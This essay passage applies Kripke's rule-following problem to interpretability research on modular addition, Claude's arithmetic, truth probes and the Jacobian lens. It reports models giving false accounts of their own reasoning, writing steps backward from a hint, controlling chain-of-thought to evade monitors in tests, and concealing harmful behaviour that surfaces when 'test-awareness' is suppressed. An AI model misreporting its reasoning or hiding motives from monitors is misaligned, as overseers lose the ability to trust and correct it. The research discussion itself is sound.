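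Those examples fit modular addition, but they also fit a quus-like function that agrees with it on the training pairs and gives 5 for all the others. At first the network learned a function roughly like this. It soon answered the training pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly.

The researchers then worked out how the trained network gets its answers. It treats each number as a position on several dials:

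1. On dial k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113. The network represents this angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the angles x and y of the two numbers, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds up the results from all the dials, and the c with the highest total is its answer.

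The main network uses five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single dial would give some wrong answers nearly the same score as the correct one. On the dial with k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If the five dials count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the wrong one scores about 1.4.

This description accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores the network gives to possible answers. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others.

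A computer can check the network's answers for all 12,769 pairs, so we don't need this analysis to find out which function the network computes. The check would rule out any rival function that differs from modular addition on even one pair. Ordinary addition can't be checked this way because there are infinitely many sums. The mechanism matters more to someone who has seen only the training pairs. She could use the weights to predict the network's answers to the other 70% and explain why they are correct.

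The mechanism also bears on the problem of mistakes, which troubled dispositionalists. Nanda and colleagues found that the dials formed before the network's answers to new pairs became reliable, and that the answers improved when training removed the memorised answers that were interfering with the dials. So for a while the network contained a working method of addition and still gave wrong answers. Someone who says that it was adding, with interference, can point to the part that does the adding. But the memorised answers were also part of the network, and the weights don't show which part should count as what it "meant".

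Even a complete analysis of the network cannot rule out one kind of deviant interpretation. Suppose each symbol n in the input and output stands for 2n modulo 113. Every answer that was correct on the ordinary reading is still correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The dial with k = 14 becomes a dial with k = 7, and no weight changes. The successor reading of the stranger's three stones is the same kind of reinterpretation. If the symbol "1" stands for one and not two, it does so because of how the researchers use it.

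Two networks can also give the same answer to every sum but compute it differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. We wouldn't normally say they had learned different functions. Similarly, a child who counts on her fingers and an accountant who adds in columns both mean addition by "plus".

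### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has studied ordinary addition in a much larger system. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. They built a replacement model that imitates most of Haiku's activity using 30 million features, many of which people can label. They traced which features influence which others when Haiku answers a given question, then tested their hypotheses by altering activations in Haiku itself.

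On the question 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One produces a rough total, near 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a method like the dials.

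The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active where nobody has written a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959, and the feature contributes to its answer, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature stands for a step in addition and isn't just a response to the way people write sums.

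The two paths the model uses for 36 + 59 are weaker evidence that it means plus for numbers of every size. Someone who adds in columns repeats the same small step however long the numbers are. Nothing in the two paths repeats in this way, and an estimate of "near 92" doesn't help with twenty-digit numbers. The model may have other methods for those, but a researcher would have to find them separately.

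The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced this longer exchange and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but learned to do arithmetic through training that didn't show it a method.

The model's reply describes a valid way to show that 95 is correct, but it seems to be false as a report of what the model did. When Kripke's speaker cited a rule, the sceptic answered that the words of the rule needed interpreting. Here the words are clear enough, but the rule didn't produce the answer. Similarly, an adult who sees at a glance that 36 + 59 is 95 may recite the method she learned at school if a child asks how she knew. An interpreter can accept that the model has the right sum, and even that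 it means plus, without accepting its account of how it got there.

The evidence for the mismatch has limits too. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they have tried, and even then it captures only a small part of what happens inside the model. The part it misses could include a carrying step, though the features they found account for the answer without one.

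### Reasoning written before the answer

A model gave that explanation after answering, but many systems now write out their reasoning first. That text becomes part of the input to the next step, so it is better evidence of how they reach their answers. Chalmers notes that such reasoning is already in sentences and sometimes includes goals and probabilities, so at its best it would be a thought log that needed no further translation. But it may leave out important attitudes and misrepresent those it includes.

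Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a model's written reasoning matched its internal computation in some cases but not in others. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched what the researchers found inside the model, including the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

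The written reasoning of newer models isn't a safer guide in every respect. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's most capable widely available model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI concludes that monitors can rely on this reasoning less than before, and that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading it.

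These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it conceals its reasons in ordinary use. OpenAI also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. OpenAI has seen no evidence that the model hides a second line of reasoning inside apparently unrelated text, which would be a real example of a deviant interpretation. A more modest worry is that if a model can leave a motive out of its written reasoning, the motive's absence there is weak evidence that the model didn't have it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on what agents had written, and such evidence may be harder to use with later systems.

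### Probes for truth

Suppose the engineer who relies on the bridge system wants to know whether it represents "this bridge is safe" as true, whatever it prints. He could train a probe, a small program that classifies the system's internal states. He feeds the system statements he knows to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", and for each one records the activations at some layer as a list of numbers h. He then looks for a list of weights w and a number b such that w·h + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, he has some reason to think the system represents truth.

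Most people also believe the true statements in his list, and writers assert them more often than their opposites. A probe that detects what most people believe will therefore do as well on the list as one that detects truth, but it will fail on common misconceptions. "Commonly believed" thus plays the role that "grue" played for the emeralds. Chalmers reports the complaint that correlations are easy to find.

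The engineer can add misconceptions to the list if he knows they are false. He can't add statements when he doesn't know whether they are true, and those are the ones he wanted the probe for. If he labels the bridge with the corroded cable "safe" because it looks sound to him, he trains the probe to reproduce his judgment.

In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two published methods for identifying a language model's beliefs from its internal activations. Both failed to generalise in basic ways. For instance, a probe trained on plain statements could do badly on their negations. One of the methods, which doesn't need statements labelled true or false, looks for something in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Truth fits this pattern, but being what most people believe fits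 it nearly as well. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that even if language models have beliefs, such methods are unlikely to identify them, for both conceptual and practical reasons.

Role-play raises another problem, which *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discusses along with spurious correlations. If a user asks a model to play a man who thinks the Earth is flat, and the model says the Earth is flat, it isn't obvious whether a lie detector should flag the statement as a lie. The statement is false, but the character believes it and the user asked the model to play him.

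Evidence from probes is more convincing when researchers also alter the activations and see how the system's behaviour changes. In an experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. They then altered the activations so that a probe read a white piece where there was a black one. The network's moves became more suited to a board with a white piece there, so it was using the state that the probe had found. The researchers could always check the probes' readings against the board, but there is no complete record of true statements for checking a probe that is meant to read whether a statement is true.

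### States that lead to words

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the Jacobian lens, a method that doesn't rely on labelled examples. They applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measure how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They average this effect over a thousand varied texts so that the result doesn't depend on one context. This gives each word its own direction in the space of possible activations. If the current activations point strongly in the direction for "spider", the lens lists "spider".

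The lens often lists words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" at intermediate layers. The researchers replaced the model's activity in the "spider" direction with activity in the "ant" direction, and its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time.

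Another experiment used Spanish passages that never mention what language they are in. The researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations while it was reading questions about a passage:

| Task | Result without the exchange | Result after the exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
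| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage, into which someone has put a French sentence, changes language | "Yes" | "Yes" |

After the exchange, the model reports that the passage is French and draws conclusions from that, but continues it in fluent Spanish. Someone keeping a thought log for the model could record that it believes the passage is French and writes Spanish by habit, or that it has two conflicting representations and no settled belief. The researchers think that reporting the language and drawing conclusions from it involve flexible reasoning, while continuing the passage is automatic. That describes the division well, but it doesn't settle which side should count as the model's belief.

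The lens is also limited by its design, because it labels an internal state with the words that state tends to make the model say, and so translates the model's states into the model's own vocabulary. With the stranger, a lens of this kind would list "vell". If it lists "safe" while the bridge system is examining the corroded bridge, the engineer learns that the system is in a state that tends to make it say "safe", but he still doesn't know whether the system uses that word for bridges that are safe or for bridges that would look safe to the reviewer.

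The interpreter learns more from swapping one internal state for another, because this shows what the system uses a state for besides speaking. The state that the lens labels "spider" leads to the conclusion "eight legs", and replacing it with the state for "ant" changes the conclusion to "six". There is good reason to think that a state with that role in the model's reasoning is about spiders, whatever we call it.

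Even so, the lens doesn't give a unique list of the model's thoughts. There are more word directions than the activations have dimensions, so the same activations can be broken down into words in many ways. The researchers choose breakdowns that use few words, typically no more than 25, and admit that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary. Words account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. In its basic form, the lens also misses concepts that no single item in the model's vocabulary can express.

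### Whether internal states need interpreting too

Kripke's sceptic can treat an internal state as one more sign whose meaning is open to question. Suppose researchers find a state in a gem-sorting system that is active whenever the system examines a green stone and leads it to print "green". Until t, every stone that has activated the state is grue as well as green. The state therefore carries information about both properties, and the system has used it for stones that have both. The sceptic can say that the state represents grue, just as he said that the woman might have meant quount by "count".

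Researchers can answer part of this before t. A system that used the state for grue things would have to respond to the date, or to whether anyone had examined the stone before. If researchers trace what influences the state and find no path from either, they can predict that it will also be active for green stones in 2041. They can also alter the system's representation of the date and see whether the sorting changes. This is better than telling the system that it is 2041, which it may not believe. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens sometimes listed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while they were testing a model, and that suppressing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour the model had otherwise concealed.

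The sceptic will reply that the researchers have also interpreted the state that "carries the date", and that it may instead carry a grue-like counterpart that will start to differ from the real date in 2040. But he now has to reinterpret two states together, and his readings must fit every experiment in which researchers alter one and watch the other. Mr. B faced the same pressure when he tried to change only his colour words. If the sceptic reinterprets all the states at once and preserves every connection between them, his reading resembles the doubled numbers in the adding network and changes no prediction about the system.

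The sceptic could also accept the prediction and say that the system means grue and will make mistakes from 2040 onwards. No mechanism rules this out, because a mechanism determines what a system will do, and the sceptic is asking what it ought to do. An interpreter can reject the suggestion for Lewis's reason, that it attributes pointless errors to the system, but that reason doesn't come from inspecting the activations.

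Kripke's point about machines that break down applies here too. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the ones their dials predicted, its error on new pairs (the usual measure of how far a network's scores are from the correct answers) fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. They measured the error against modular addition, so calling the rest of the network's activity noise assumes that modular addition is what the network was meant to compute. A team that had wanted the quus-like function would have called the same network a failure. As with Blackburn's two identical calculators, nothing in the weights would show which team was right.

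The engineer with the corroded bridge has a narrower question, and inspection can help him more. He can alter the states that seem to carry the sensors' evidence of corrosion, then those that seem to carry how the bridge looks in photographs, and see which alterations change the system's answer. If only the second kind matters, he should stop reading "safe" as a report on the bridge's condition. The result depends on whether he has identified the two kinds of state correctly, and he can test that only on bridges whose condition he knows by other means.
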